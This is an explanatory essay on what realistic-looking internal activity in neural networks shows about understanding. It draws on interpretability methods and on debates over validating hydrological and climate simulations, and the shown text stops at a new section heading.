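# When Realistic Internal Activity in an AI Model Is Evidence of Understanding

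## What is being claimed when a model's internal activity is said to show understanding?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through many simple arithmetic steps. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on neural networks called language models, which take in text and compute which words are likely to follow. Engineers design the training procedure, and training sets the billions of numbers the network uses in its calculations. Nobody writes down the method the network uses to answer a question or play a game. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out that method by examining the inside of the network.

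Researchers have found parts of networks that respond to a single concept, internal layouts that mirror a game board, and ways of turning a network's internal numbers into sentences that read like someone reasoning. Because such findings often look like thought, it is easy to say that the network understands the concept, the board or the problem. That claim can mean several things, some much stronger than others, and evidence for the weaker versions is much easier to get.

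### What researchers record

A network holds two sorts of numbers. The weights stay fixed once training ends. The activations are the numbers that the network computes between its input and its output, and they change with every input. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, text arrives as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token gets its own vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe this vector as a shared channel: every layer of the network reads from it and adds its own result to it. After layer ℓ the vector is therefore

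h_ℓ = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + … + (a_ℓ + m_ℓ)

where h_0 stands for the token as it came in, a_k for what layer k added by moving information between tokens, and m_k for what it added by transforming the information at each token. Since the contributions simply add up, a researcher can ask how much any one part put in.

Recording activations takes a few lines of code. The researcher runs the network on an input and saves a copy of the vector at each chosen layer. This needs no electrodes and adds no measurement noise. The researcher can also repeat the run, overwrite some of the numbers partway through and see how the later computation changes. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) say in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that this level of access and control is "simply not possible in biological systems". This access requires the network's files, so someone who can use a model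 only through a company's website doesn't have it.

One way activations can look realistic is by resembling a brain's activity. To test this, researchers show the same pictures to a network and to a person or animal, measure how much each system's responses differ between every pair of pictures, and compare the two sets of differences. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) reports that networks trained on visual tasks correspond surprisingly well with the visual cortex, even when nobody has adjusted them to match it. It also warns that once researchers adjust each network to fit the brain data, a good fit may no longer indicate that the network and the brain represent things alike.

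Activations can also match human concepts. Single positions in the vector often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look instead for features, which are usually directions in the space of possible activations. They measure a feature's strength by projecting the vector onto its direction. A widely used tool, the sparse autoencoder, rewrites activations as sums of a few features from a large learned set. On big models it yields millions of features, many of which are easy for people to label. Other methods translate activations directly into plain language, which gives the most lifelike results.

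### Two words with two meanings each

To a climate scientist, a model represents something outside itself. A US National Research Council committee report (National Academies Press) defines a model as "a representation of some portion of the world in a readily manipulatable form". That portion of the world is the model's target. In the narrow sense given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), a computer simulation is a program that works through an approximation of such a model step by step. An AI model is a trained network that people use or study for its own sake, and it need not represent anything.

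The two senses meet when neuroscientists use image-recognising networks as models of the visual cortex, and when other scientists train networks on data from their field and then look inside for knowledge they lack. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point out that in the second case a mechanism found in the network is at first only a source of hypotheses about what the field studies. The network may predict the data by a different process from the one that produced them.

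"Understanding" is ambiguous too, since it can belong to the scientist or to the system. Sharkey and colleagues mean the scientist's understanding. On their definition, people understand a network's decision-making when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict what it will do or achieve another practical goal. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) is about the system's understanding, and treats the researcher's instruments as irrelevant to it because they are not part of the network when it runs. Either kind of understanding can exist without the other. An engineer understands a pocket calculator completely, but few people would say the calculator understands arithmetic. A network might also grasp something about proteins that no researcher can yet explain.

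These ambiguities matter when we borrow standards from simulation, where scientists have argued about realistic-looking models for decades. Two of their basic terms, verification and validation, apply here with some adjustment. Verification is checking that a program correctly carries out its intended equations or design. Validation is checking a model against the system it is meant to represent, for an intended use. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) gives the usual shorthand that verification is about solving the equations right and validation is about solving the right equations. It also distinguishes validation from tuning (or calibration), which is adjusting a model's parameters until its output matches chosen observations. Data used for tuning cannot then count as an independent test.

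Verification covers rather little of a trained network. Engineers can check that the software multiplies and adds as designed, but no design exists for the method that training produced. Validation is difficult for a different reason, because there is no agreement on what a language model is a model of. It might be a model of the people who wrote its training text, of the world they wrote about, or only of the text. The rule about tuning also applies strongly here. Training adjusts a language model until its output resembles human writing, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the model produces the writing in a human way. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small transformer that learned a form of addition in which the total wraps round, as on a clock face. It used Fourier transforms, a technique from the mathematics of waves, where a person would carry digits.

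We can get around the missing target by validating a researcher's explanation of the network. When a researcher says that certain components of a network compare two numbers and pass on the larger, that explanation is a model in the scientist's sense, and its target is the network. Researchers can inspect this target down to the last digit, which climate scientists cannot do with the atmosphere.

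### Looking right and working as described

A model can match its target's behaviour without explaining it. In *When mechanistic models explain*, the philosopher Craver mentions a Tinkertoy machine that plays unbeatable tic-tac-toe, but nobody thinks its gears explain how people play. Similarly, two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, though hardly anyone multiplies that way. The difference matters to Craver because a description of the real mechanism lets us predict what will happen when conditions change or something breaks, and a match with past behaviour often does not. Weather forecasting has the same difficulty. *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations* (2026) observes that the usual error scores measure whether a learned model reaches the correct state but give little information about whether it followed the correct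 process.

Surface fidelity is resemblance between what a model shows, in behaviour or in activity, and what the real or supposed process would show. Mechanistic adequacy is a stronger property: the model's parts and their causal relations match the explanation given, closely enough for the purpose at hand. (Judging models by purpose in this way goes by the name of adequacy-for-purpose.)

Weisberg's *Validating Idealized Models* describes two simulations of the beech forests that once covered central Europe, which grew as a patchwork of different ages and species. The simpler one divides the forest into squares that pass from open ground through birch and mixed woodland to mature beech. It has one more rule, that when an old beech falls, the tree to its north is suddenly exposed to the sun and may die too. The later simulation adds tree heights, crowns and storms. Both produce patches, and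 so have surface fidelity in that respect, but an ecologist cannot learn from patchiness alone how much sun and wind contribute to it in a real forest.

A pattern of activations that looks like a concept can be as uninformative about a network's method as a fluent sentence is. Both are uninformative if networks with quite different methods would produce them too. Internal activity can therefore be a surface feature, just as output can, and finding it does not by itself reveal the mechanism.

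### The ladder of claims

A researcher who records a pattern of activity in a network can make a series of claims about it, each stronger than the last: the information is present, it can be read out, it affects the output, it does so in the role claimed, and the whole amounts to understanding. The weaker claims follow distinctions that *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) collected from philosophy, neuroscience and computer science. The stronger claims draw more on Hu and colleagues.

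**One claim is that the information is present.** This requires only that the model's internal state depend statistically on the thing in question, a standard almost everything meets. Green leaves carry information about past sunlight in this sense, as Baker and colleagues note. An encrypted file also contains the letter that someone typed, even though nobody can read it without the key.

**It can be read out.** The information is in a form that a simple reader can extract, as when a nurse can tell from a patient's pulse that the patient is agitated. In a network, the reader is usually a probe, a small classifier trained to extract a chosen piece of information from the activations. Information can be present without being readable in this way. The signals leaving the eye contain the identity of the object in view, since the brain works it out from them, but a simple classifier cannot recover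 it from those signals.

**The activity affects the output.** Supporting this claim requires an intervention, because a successful probe shows only that information can be read from the activity. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image networks that count objects. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the parts of the activations that corresponded to the objects, but swapping those activations did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the swaps changed the answer, although the probes recovered little about the count. The claims therefore don't form a strict ladder, since a part of the model can strongly affect the output even when a simple probe finds almost nothing in it.

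**The activity plays the role claimed for it.** A radio needs its fuse to play music, but the tuning dial selects the station. One can show this by turning the dial a set distance and getting the predicted station at the same volume. Hu and colleagues ask for the same kind of test in networks, where researchers state the operation a component is supposed to perform, then predict which later quantities should change, how they should change, and which should stay the same. Cruder interventions can mislead. When researchers suddenly silence a certain song region in a zebra finch's brain, the singing breaks down at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the bird recovers its song. The sudden silencing had disturbed other circuits downstream. Networks have the opposite problem, because later components can partly make up for one that a researcher has removed, which hides its contribution.

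Roles also have to fit together. Before a mouse moves, neurons on both sides of its brain show preparatory activity. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity recovered quickly, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the waiting period ended. It took both experiments to suggest that the two sides are partly redundant and that each can restore the other.

**The mechanism as a whole amounts to understanding.** A visitor who has memorised "second left, then right at the church" and someone who knows the town can both get to the station, but only the person who knows the town will get there when the road is closed. Theories of understanding disagree about what else an established mechanism needs to count as understanding.

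Much of the vocabulary leaves unclear which of these claims a researcher is making. Craver calls "encode" and "represent" filler terms, words that name an activity without any account of what the activity is. "Feature" is also unclear, because Barez and colleagues define it as both predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it, while other researchers use it for anything a sparse autoencoder finds. A researcher who writes "the network represents the board" might be reporting a probe result or a fully tested mechanism, and readers have to check the experiments to find out which.

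### How much a finding should change one's mind

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher of science Wendy Parker asks whether a simulation result would have been unlikely if the hypothesis were false. She thinks too many evaluations skip this question and only compare the simulation's output with observations. The likelihood ratio puts her question in numerical form. It is the probability of a finding if the claim is true, divided by its probability if a rival claim is true. Multiplying the odds one gave the claim before the finding by this ratio gives the odds one should give it afterwards.

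In an invented example, a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a network contains a certain mechanism, then finds a striking pattern in its activations. If 90% of networks with the mechanism show the pattern, and so do 80% of networks without it, the ratio is 0.90 / 0.80 = 1.125. Multiplying the even starting odds by this ratio gives 1.125 to 1, so the researcher's confidence rises from 50% to about 53%. If only 5% of networks without the mechanism show the pattern, the ratio is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, and confidence rises to about 95%. The results differ only because the pattern is rarer in networks without the mechanism in the second case.

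In the first case, failing to find the pattern would have been more informative than finding it, because the ratio would be 0.10 / 0.20 and belief would fall to 33%. Weak findings add up slowly. Ten of them with a ratio of 1.125 each would raise belief to about 76%, assuming they are independent, which ten pictures of the same activations rarely are. The result also depends on the starting belief. Someone who gave the mechanism one chance in ten would reach 67% after the stronger test.

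Researchers need a null model to estimate the second number in the ratio. A null model is a comparison system built to lack the mechanism in question. Weisberg's account of the simpler beech forest in effect describes one. Without the rule about falling trees, the squares still pass through the same stages, but patches appear only if someone puts them there at the start, so within that simulation the patches are evidence of the rule. For a neural network, researchers commonly use a copy with random weights, which has learned nothing. If the pattern also appears in that copy, training did not produce it.

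Comparison with a random network, though, tests only one alternative explanation, that the trained network learned nothing. It may instead have learned a shortcut. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognise fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Such a network could show a clear internal signal whenever a fish is in the picture, while a random network would show none. The comparison would give a high ratio in favour of learning, but it would not show whether the network had learned anything about fish.

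## What does it take to validate a simulation?

Around 1990, American engineers were planning a store for high-level nuclear waste under Yucca Mountain in Nevada. They relied on computer models to predict how radioactive material might move through the rock over thousands of years, which was too long to observe directly. The US Department of Energy wanted those models validated, which it defined as determining that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world". In *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued that no test could determine this, because natural systems are never closed and more than one model can always produce the same results.

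### Why a match is only partial support

A system is closed when its description includes everything that could affect the conclusion. Mathematical proofs and parts of a computer program are closed in this sense, but an aquifer is not. A groundwater model needs a figure for how easily water passes through the rock in every block of simulated ground. The blocks are metres to kilometres wide, while the measurements usually come from much smaller samples and never cover every block. The measurements also rest on assumptions, for instance that minerals have reached chemical equilibrium with the water around them. More drilling wouldn't solve the problem, because closely spaced holes can change how the water flows. Oreskes and colleagues point out that measuring everything would require mining out the region.

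A correct model's output will match the data, but matching output doesn't prove that a model is correct. Oreskes and her co-authors imagine someone who promises to stay home and revise a paper if it rains. Finding that person at home revising the paper doesn't show that it is raining. A mismatch does show that something is wrong somewhere, but more matches, and more varied ones, only make the model more probable. They can't prove it right. Similar animal fossils in Africa and South America fitted the theory that the continents had once been joined, but before geologists accepted plate tectonics, they thought that vanished land bridges explained the fossils equally well.

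Oreskes and colleagues accept that all of this applies to any scientific hypothesis. They object to the words "verified" and "validated" because they present a matter of degree as a pass or a fail, and encourage modellers to claim a pass. They would rather call a model's fit good, fair or poor.

Modellers have never agreed on what "validation" means. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, noted that some ecologists considered it essential and others impossible. Part of this dispute is about definitions. The National Research Council's *Model Validation and Prediction* (2012) defines validation as assessing whether a quantity in the physical system lies within some tolerance of the model's prediction, where the tolerance depends on the model's intended use. A model can sometimes meet that standard without being true, so the 1994 argument refutes the Department of Energy's definition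 but not this one.

### How different models come to fit the same data

Philosophers call the problem of multiple fitting models underdetermination. A toy example shows how it arises. Suppose 100 millimetres of rain fall on a valley in a month. Some of the water evaporates (E), some seeps into deep rock (S), and the rest leaves by the river, so that

river flow = 100 − E − S

A gauge shows that the river carried off 40 of the 100 millimetres of rain. In Model A, 45 millimetres evaporate and 15 seep into the ground, which leaves 40 for the river. In Model B, 30 evaporate and 30 seep away, which also leaves 40. Any pair of values that adds up to 60 fits the gauge reading equally well, so the reading can't show which pair is correct.

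If model A is correct, model B has 15 millimetres too little evaporation and 15 millimetres too much seepage. The two errors cancel, so model B's makers could not detect them from the river data.

A mismatch is hard to interpret too. If another model predicts a flow of 50 millimetres, there is an error of 10 millimetres somewhere, but it might come from the evaporation, the seepage, a faulty rain gauge, or a process that the equation leaves out. A prediction always depends on many supporting assumptions as well as the main hypothesis, and comparing it with data tests them all at once.

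Real models have far more adjustable numbers than this. In *A manifesto for the equifinality thesis*, Beven (2005) calls it equifinality when many models fit the observations acceptably. He took the word from the study of landforms, where similar hills and valleys can have quite different histories. To test for equifinality, hydrologists run a model many times with randomly chosen parameter values and keep every version whose output comes close enough to the measurements. The good fits are commonly spread across the range of possible values rather than clustered around a single best version.

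Beven uses rainfall records to show how errors can hide one another. After a long dry spell, models often predict too little water in the river. A modeller can correct this by assuming that the first storms brought more rain than the gauges recorded. That may leave too much water in the simulated soil, but the modeller can then assume that later storms brought less rain than recorded. The simulated river flow now matches the measured flow, though the corrected rainfall may bear little relation to the rain that fell.

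Beven (2001) argues in *How far can we go in distributed hydrological modelling?* that better equations wouldn't fix this. Even perfect equations need values for the soil and rock of a particular valley, most of which is underground where nobody can measure it. Borrowing well-established values from other places doesn't help much either, because a value that works well in combination with one set of values can work badly with another.

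Different kinds of data do more to narrow down the models that fit. In 1968 the geophysicist Frank Press generated five million random models of the Earth's interior and tested them against 97 of the periods at which the planet vibrates, the travel times of earthquake waves, and the Earth's mass and moment of inertia (a measure of how its mass is spread between centre and surface). Six models passed every test, and Press rejected three of them as physically implausible. The standard model of the time failed. But in hydrology, according to Beven, measurements from many points inside a river basin have ruled out disappointingly few models.

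Beven concludes that modellers should keep all the acceptable versions, predict with the whole set, and look for measurements that would eliminate some of them. A group at the University of Arizona responded to similar results by developing better ways to find the single best version instead. But the best version tends to change with the stretch of data used to find it. Beven's approach also has a weakness, because someone has to decide what counts as acceptable. One team studying algae in a Dutch lake found that no version of its simplest model passed, so it widened its limits by 50%. *On hypothesis testing in hydrology* recommends setting the limits before running any simulation, which at least makes any later loosening visible.

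### Tuning and testing

Models A and B match the river gauge because modellers tuned their parameters to match it. Such a fit is weak evidence about a model's structure, because modellers can often tune a wrongly built model to the same data. A failure to fit is more informative. In one study Beven describes, every combination of parameter values failed 10 of the 13 tests, which is strong evidence that something was wrong with the model or the data.

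The usual remedy is to hold some data back. Hydrologists tune a model on one part of a river's record, then test it on the other. This catches a model that has only fitted chance features of the years it was tuned on. However, Oreskes and colleagues observe that the model usually fits the second part poorly and modellers then adjust it again, which turns that part into tuning data too. They call the eventual fit "forced empirical adequacy".

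Even a fair test on held-out data can separate two models only if their predictions for those data differ. Suppose only 80 millimetres of rain falls the next month, while evaporation and seepage stay the same. Both of our models predict a flow of 20, and both pass. Then loggers clear part of the valley and evaporation halves. With 100 millimetres of rain, model A now predicts a flow of 62.5 and model B predicts 55. Data from the same valley under unchanged conditions might never reveal this difference. Test sets in machine learning often have the same limitation, because they come from the same source as the training data.

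Later checks on groundwater models suggest that this matters in practice. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that compared a model's predictions with what happened. None of the five models had predicted accurately, though five is a small sample. In several cases, the modellers had tuned the model on a record too short to cover the range of conditions the site could experience. In others, the model included the wrong processes, or conditions changed in ways nobody had allowed for.

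### Trust from theory and from a record of success

Scientists often run simulations because they have few observations, as with the inside of a star, so any trust in the results must come partly from another source. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Eric Winsberg thinks this trust starts from accepted theory, such as the laws of fluid motion, which already have strong support. But a computer cannot apply those laws directly. Modellers have to divide space and time into steps, approximate whatever is smaller than a step, and sometimes put in things they know to be false, and the support for the theory doesn't extend to these additions. For example, a standard technique called artificial viscosity treats a fluid as much thicker than it is.

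Winsberg argues in *Simulated Experiments* (2003) that modelling techniques earn trust much as laboratory instruments do. Scientists use a technique on many problems over many years, learn where it works, and come to rely on it. Such techniques, in Winsberg's phrase, carry their own credentials. He borrowed the idea from the philosopher Ian Hacking, who observed that experimental methods and results can survive big changes in theory.

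Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss objected that this is nothing new. In their view, verification is a matter for mathematicians, and validation raises the same questions for a simulation as for any other model. Winsberg replied that modellers can't always separate verification from validation. They sometimes choose equations whose errors will cancel the errors introduced by dividing space and time into discrete steps. Neither the equations nor the method of solving them would be right alone, and only the combination has been shown to work. This seems a good reply, and it also shows that cancelling errors, which can make a bad model look sound, are sometimes a deliberate part of a useful one.

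Wendy Parker has pointed out that Winsberg's account suits physics better than fields with no established theory to start from. Thomas Schelling's well-known simulation of segregation comes from such a field. Two groups live on a chessboard, and people move if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. Even a mild preference for similar neighbours produces a sharply divided board. The board looks like a segregated city, but no accepted theory of human behaviour supports the rules, and philosophers disagree about whether the simulation explains real segregation or only shows how segregation could happen. Trained neural networks are closer to this case than to fluid dynamics, since researchers have no established theory of what training should produce.

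John Symons and Ramón Alvarado have a different worry, described in the 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Trusting a method does not automatically justify trusting everything built with it. Before we trust a person's calculations, we want to know whether that person is good at mathematics, even though we already trust mathematics itself. A large simulation may combine familiar techniques in a new way, and it then needs its own track record.

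Records can mislead too, because failures often go unpublished. Beven's doctoral model of a small British river basin, finished in 1975, got the stream flow and the water table wrong. He never published the results, and says it was far easier at the time to publish simulations of hypothetical cases.

### Adequate for what?

A model's past success supports using it for the same kind of job. Parker (2009) argues in *Confirmation and adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling* that a good fit between output and data may confirm that a model is adequate for a particular purpose, but not the model itself. She explains why more fully in *Model Evaluation* (2020). Modellers usually know from the start that some of their assumptions are false, so there is little point in collecting evidence that the whole model is true. And if they treat each good fit as support for the whole model, they will start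 to trust results that the fit never tested. In *Let's not confirm (or falsify) our models* (2017), she warns of "confidence creep", which is apparently this problem.

Model B illustrates her point. It predicts the river's flow correctly as long as the valley stays as it is, so a water company could use it for that. But someone who used it to find out how fast the deep rock was filling with water would get twice the true rate. The model's accuracy on flow is not evidence that it has seepage right, because its errors in seepage and evaporation cancel out.

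Parker gives two definitions of adequacy. A model is adequate in a single instance if using it achieves the purpose, even by luck. It is adequate for a type of use if using it in that way is very likely to achieve the purpose. She imagines forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center using a model to predict whether the sea will rise above dangerous levels at certain places in the next 48 hours. One correct forecast makes the model adequate in that instance. To be adequate for the type of use, the model must nearly always be right when those forecasters use it with their normal method in normal conditions.

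Whether a model is adequate depends on the user, the method and the circumstances, as well as on the model and its target. A set of equations can be very accurate and still fail as an explanation if its users can't pick out the important causes. A simplification that is harmless with good starting data may magnify the errors in poor data.

Testing a model's adequacy is therefore different from testing its accuracy. Evaluators can check how accurately a model represents its target one feature at a time, but a large error in one component may not count against the model's adequacy if another component compensates for it. Weather forecasters, for example, routinely correct their models' known biases after the run. An evaluator therefore needs a hypothesis about how the model succeeds before she can say how well a component should match the data. The model might keep all its errors small or have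 large errors that offset one another. Checking the components can reveal which, and from that she can tell when the model is likely to fail.

Evaluators can sometimes test a model's adequacy directly, by trying it on a sample of the jobs it is meant for, but often they can't. For example, they need to know whether a model of drifting radioactive material works before a reactor accident happens. The model's makers might test it on other materials in other places, but if those places are flat and the reactor stands among hills, a success is only weak support. Parker describes a Dutch team that wanted to compare water policies for the Rhine delta up to 2100. The team checked its model against past water levels and asked experts whether the model's responses to changes in the dikes looked plausible. From a list of such checks, the team concluded that the model was fit for purpose, but it didn't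 explain why those checks together were enough. Parker thinks the step from the checks to the conclusion often goes unexplained.

Parker answers several objections. Joel Katzav thinks the standard is too demanding for climate models, because we may never know whether they are adequate for precise long-term predictions. He suggests asking only whether their results are real possibilities. Parker replies that revealing possibilities is itself a purpose, and an easier one to test for. Another objection is that some scientists just want an accurate description, and she says that this can be a purpose too. Others worry that her view counts a good model as inadequate because someone uses it badly. She answers that the model is inadequate only for that user in that situation, and that the best remedy may be to change the method. She also agrees that accuracy matters for many purposes, but a model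 that is too slow or complicated to use can stop scientists from reaching their goals, as an inaccurate one can.

A harder question is who chooses the purpose. Some of the Yucca Mountain modellers said their models only needed to be adequate for showing compliance with federal regulations. Oreskes and colleagues objected that this assumes the regulations are adequate. Some of the modellers also considered it a waste of resources to test models under conditions that the regulations didn't cover. Oreskes and colleagues defended such tests because success in varied conditions is evidence that a model includes the right processes. Parker's view can accommodate these tests, but it can't be used to decide which purposes are worth having.

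### When the purpose is to explain

For some purposes, it matters how a model gets its answer. Parker gives the example of predicting an event for roughly the right reasons, by accounting for the main factors that cause it. Explanation requires more. In *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011), the philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver proposed that a model in neuroscience explains something only if its variables correspond to parts, activities or other features of the mechanism responsible, and the relations between those variables correspond to causal relations in the mechanism.

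One of their examples concerns people who move both index fingers from side to side in parallel, like windscreen wipers, and gradually speed up. At a certain speed, the fingers slip into moving as mirror images. A short equation predicts this change very well, but its variables describe the rhythm of the fingers, not anything in the nervous system. Kaplan and Craver regard the equation as a compact description of the behaviour. It does not identify what in the brain or muscles causes the change.

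The usual reply is that scientists often explain things with idealised models. Physicists, for example, explain the pressure of a gas by treating its molecules as points. Parker notes that leaving out a known cause can even be the best way to learn what it contributes, since one can compare the results with and without it. Kaplan and Craver can accept these cases, because their rule doesn't require every detail, and a gas model that ignores the size of molecules still includes moving molecules that hit the walls.

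The philosopher Collin Rice goes further, arguing that many idealised models distort their targets as a whole and explain through a mixture of assumptions that nobody can assess one at a time. If he is right, some models explain even though we can't sort them into parts that match the mechanism and parts that don't. Such a model might explain why many different kinds of system behave in the same way. It would be less useful to someone who wants to know which mechanism a particular system has, such as a researcher trying to explain how one neural network works.

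## How do climate scientists decide what a model can be trusted for?

Engineers planning a sea wall may need to know how warm the world will be in 2080, but nobody can check a projection for 2080 in time to help them. Climate scientists have therefore had to find other reasons to trust a model and work out which uses those reasons support. They have also had to deal with models that reproduce the past about equally well but disagree about the future.

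### What a climate model calculates

A climate model divides the atmosphere and ocean into a grid of boxes and calculates, in short time steps, how air, water and energy move between them. Its core equations come from well-established physics, such as Newton's laws and the laws of thermodynamics. But many important processes are much smaller than a box, which is often tens of kilometres wide or more. Modellers estimate the overall effect of these processes from average conditions in the box, using a formula called a parameterisation.

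Song, Werapitiya and colleagues (2025), in *Radiative and Precipitation Processes Make it Easier to Match the Temperature Record*, give the formula that CAM6, an American model of the atmosphere, uses for the rate at which cloud droplets merge into rain:

rate = a × q^b × N^(−c)

Here q is the amount of water in the cloud and N is the number of droplets per cubic centimetre. The rate falls as N rises, because when more droplets share the same water, each is smaller and merges less easily. The model can't simulate individual droplet collisions, and the right values of a, b and c are uncertain, so modellers have to choose them.

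Some parameterisations include things that don't exist. One cloud scheme sometimes produced particles that were too large on average, so its makers added a process that breaks particles up, though real clouds have no such process. Other models put wetlands along coasts that have none, because grid boxes that are part land and part sea cause trouble where the land and ocean calculations meet. Winsberg, Morrison and Harvard call such inventions "pseudo-detail" in *Climate Models for Guiding Action*. They help the model give reliable results for some purposes, but they don't reliably represent the small features they seem to show.

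Researchers studying the Great Lakes make a related distinction between representing the lakes and resolving them. A model represents the lakes if someone inspecting it finds things that look like lakes, but it resolves them only if it reliably shows how they affect the surrounding weather. A crude lake surface may be enough to estimate global warming, but Winsberg and colleagues explain that projecting rainfall in Michigan requires a three-dimensional lake that exchanges heat and water with the air.

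### How modellers test a model

Modellers begin with verification, checking, for instance, that errors in the calculation don't make the simulated atmosphere gain or lose energy. Then they compare the simulated climate with the real one. They make most of these comparisons through the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), which began in 1995 with 21 models and now involves more than 100. Each group simulates the climate from the mid-nineteenth century onwards, using estimates of past greenhouse gases, pollution and land use, and anyone can compare the results with observations.

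This comparison does not rank models reliably. *Systematic Benchmarking of Climate Models* (Hassler, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model's rank depends strongly on which measure and set of observations scientists choose. Errors can also cancel out, so scientists test processes separately too. For example, they might sort satellite observations by cloud type and check whether a model produces each type as often as it occurs.

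Another test is to compare old projections with later measurements. Scientists have done this for the rise in global temperature projected by models built between the 1970s and the early 2000s. This is one of the fairest tests available, because the builders couldn't have tuned their models to temperatures that nobody had measured yet. It is also slow, and modellers have usually replaced the model by the time the results are in.

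Comparing models with one another is quicker. Winsberg and colleagues think a result is generally more believable if all the models produce it, though agreement doesn't guarantee that it is right. If the results differ and nobody knows why, users should be cautious about all the models.

In a perfect-model test, one model stands in for the real world. Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates*, used one to check a method for estimating future warming from past trends. They left out one model, fitted the method to the rest, and used it to predict the missing model's future warming from its simulated past. They repeated this for each run of the missing model, since runs with slightly different starting conditions have different weather. The spread in the predictions showed how much natural fluctuations could skew them.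 The advantage of such a test is that the right answer is known, but the test can't reveal a fault that every model shares, because the model standing in for the Earth has it too.

### The same past and a different future

Two quantities largely determine how much a climate model warms. Forcing is the change in the planet's energy budget that some outside influence causes, in watts per square metre (W/m²). Greenhouse gases add energy, while most aerosols (fine particles, many of them from burning fuel) reflect sunlight and take some away. Sensitivity is how much the planet eventually warms for each unit of forcing. If we ignore the time the ocean takes to heat up,

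warming = sensitivity × forcing

In this invented example, both models have the same greenhouse gases but different aerosols:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Past forcing from greenhouse gases (W/m²) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Past forcing from aerosols (W/m²) | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Total past forcing (W/m²) | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Sensitivity (°C per W/m²) | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| **Past warming (°C)** | **1.0** | **1.0** |
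| Later forcing (W/m²) | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| **Later warming (°C)** | **2.0** | **4.0** |

Both models match an observed warming of 1 °C because model B's stronger aerosol cooling offsets its higher sensitivity, as evaporation and seepage offset each other in the valley. Later, greenhouse gases build up while countries clean up their air, and the total forcing reaches 4 in both models. Model B then warms twice as much as model A.

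Real models have shown the same pattern. Kiehl's *Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity* (2007) reported that total human forcing differed by a factor of two across a wide range of models, and that models with higher sensitivity tended to have lower forcing. Much of the difference came from aerosol forcing, which varied threefold.

Knutti (2008), in *Why are climate models reproducing the observed global surface warming so well?*, found a similar but fairly weak relation in the next set of models, with a correlation of about −0.5. He used an equation that allows for the heat going into the ocean, and which we can rearrange as

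sensitivity = warming / (forcing − ocean heat uptake)

Knutti used 0.7 °C for the observed warming and 0.7 W/m² for the heat going into the ocean. With a forcing of 1.8 W/m², the average in those models, the sensitivity has to be 0.7 / (1.8 − 0.7), or about 0.64 °C per W/m². If aerosols cancel another 0.5 W/m², it has to be 0.7 / 0.6, or about 1.17, which is nearly twice as high. Aerosols could plausibly cancel that much more, because only 7 of the 23 models included the main way they make clouds brighter.

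Some scientists concluded that the models' good fit to past warming gave a false sense of certainty. Knutti disagreed. He thought it natural that model builders, who all know how much the world has warmed, would let that knowledge affect their choices. He argued that past warming should count as a constraint that rules out some combinations of sensitivity and forcing, not as an independent test that the models have passed. This seems right, so the usual rule for tuning data applies. Knutti also noted that the case for human influence on the climate rests mainly on the pattern of warming across regions and over time, which natural causes can't reproduce even if scientists scale up their effects. Matching that pattern by adjusting a couple of numbers is much harder than matching the total amount of warming.

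The compensation persisted in the project's sixth generation of models. *Compensation Between Cloud Feedback and Aerosol-Cloud Interaction in CMIP6 Models* (2021) reports that models whose clouds amplify warming more also have more cooling from aerosols' effects on clouds, and that the two effects offset each other over the historical period.

Song and colleagues found the same relation in more than 200 versions of CAM6 that nobody had tuned to match past warming, so tuning, the obvious explanation, isn't needed to produce it. The versions had different values for 45 uncertain parameters, and those with more aerosol cooling still tended to have clouds that amplified warming more. Song and colleagues traced this to how readily clouds turn their water into rain, which affects how clouds respond to both pollution and warming.

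They then measured how much this weakens the evidence from past warming. Using a very simple climate model, they drew 1,000 random pairs of values for aerosol cooling and cloud response, and counted how many reproduced the observed warming. The share was 28% when the two values were unrelated and 42% when they tended to offset each other. Matching past warming therefore rules out fewer wrong combinations when the values offset each other, and the combinations that matched gave a wider range of future warming.

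### What tuning leaves undecided

Modellers tune a climate model mainly by adjusting its cloud parameters until the energy entering and leaving the top of the atmosphere is correct. They can easily check whether they have succeeded, but many different settings work. Hassler and colleagues describe an experiment by Mauritsen and co-workers, who tuned one model in several ways. The resulting versions had global averages that looked equally plausible, but their regional climates differed, and their warming from extra carbon dioxide differed by more than 0.5 °C.

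Experiments like that one show what tuning can change, but disclosing everything that happened while a model was being built is harder. A group may revise its model's physics because the sensitivity looks unrealistic, without thinking of this as tuning. It may also choose one estimate of past pollution over another, or leave out an uncertain effect, because the result then agrees better with the thermometer record. Knutti remarked that outsiders can't know what was decided for each model. A list of the final settings doesn't solve this, since it omits the versions the group tried and rejected. Some researchers now train a neural network to imitate a climate model and use it to search for settings that match many observations at once, which at least makes the targets explicit.

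### Why models are not independent witnesses

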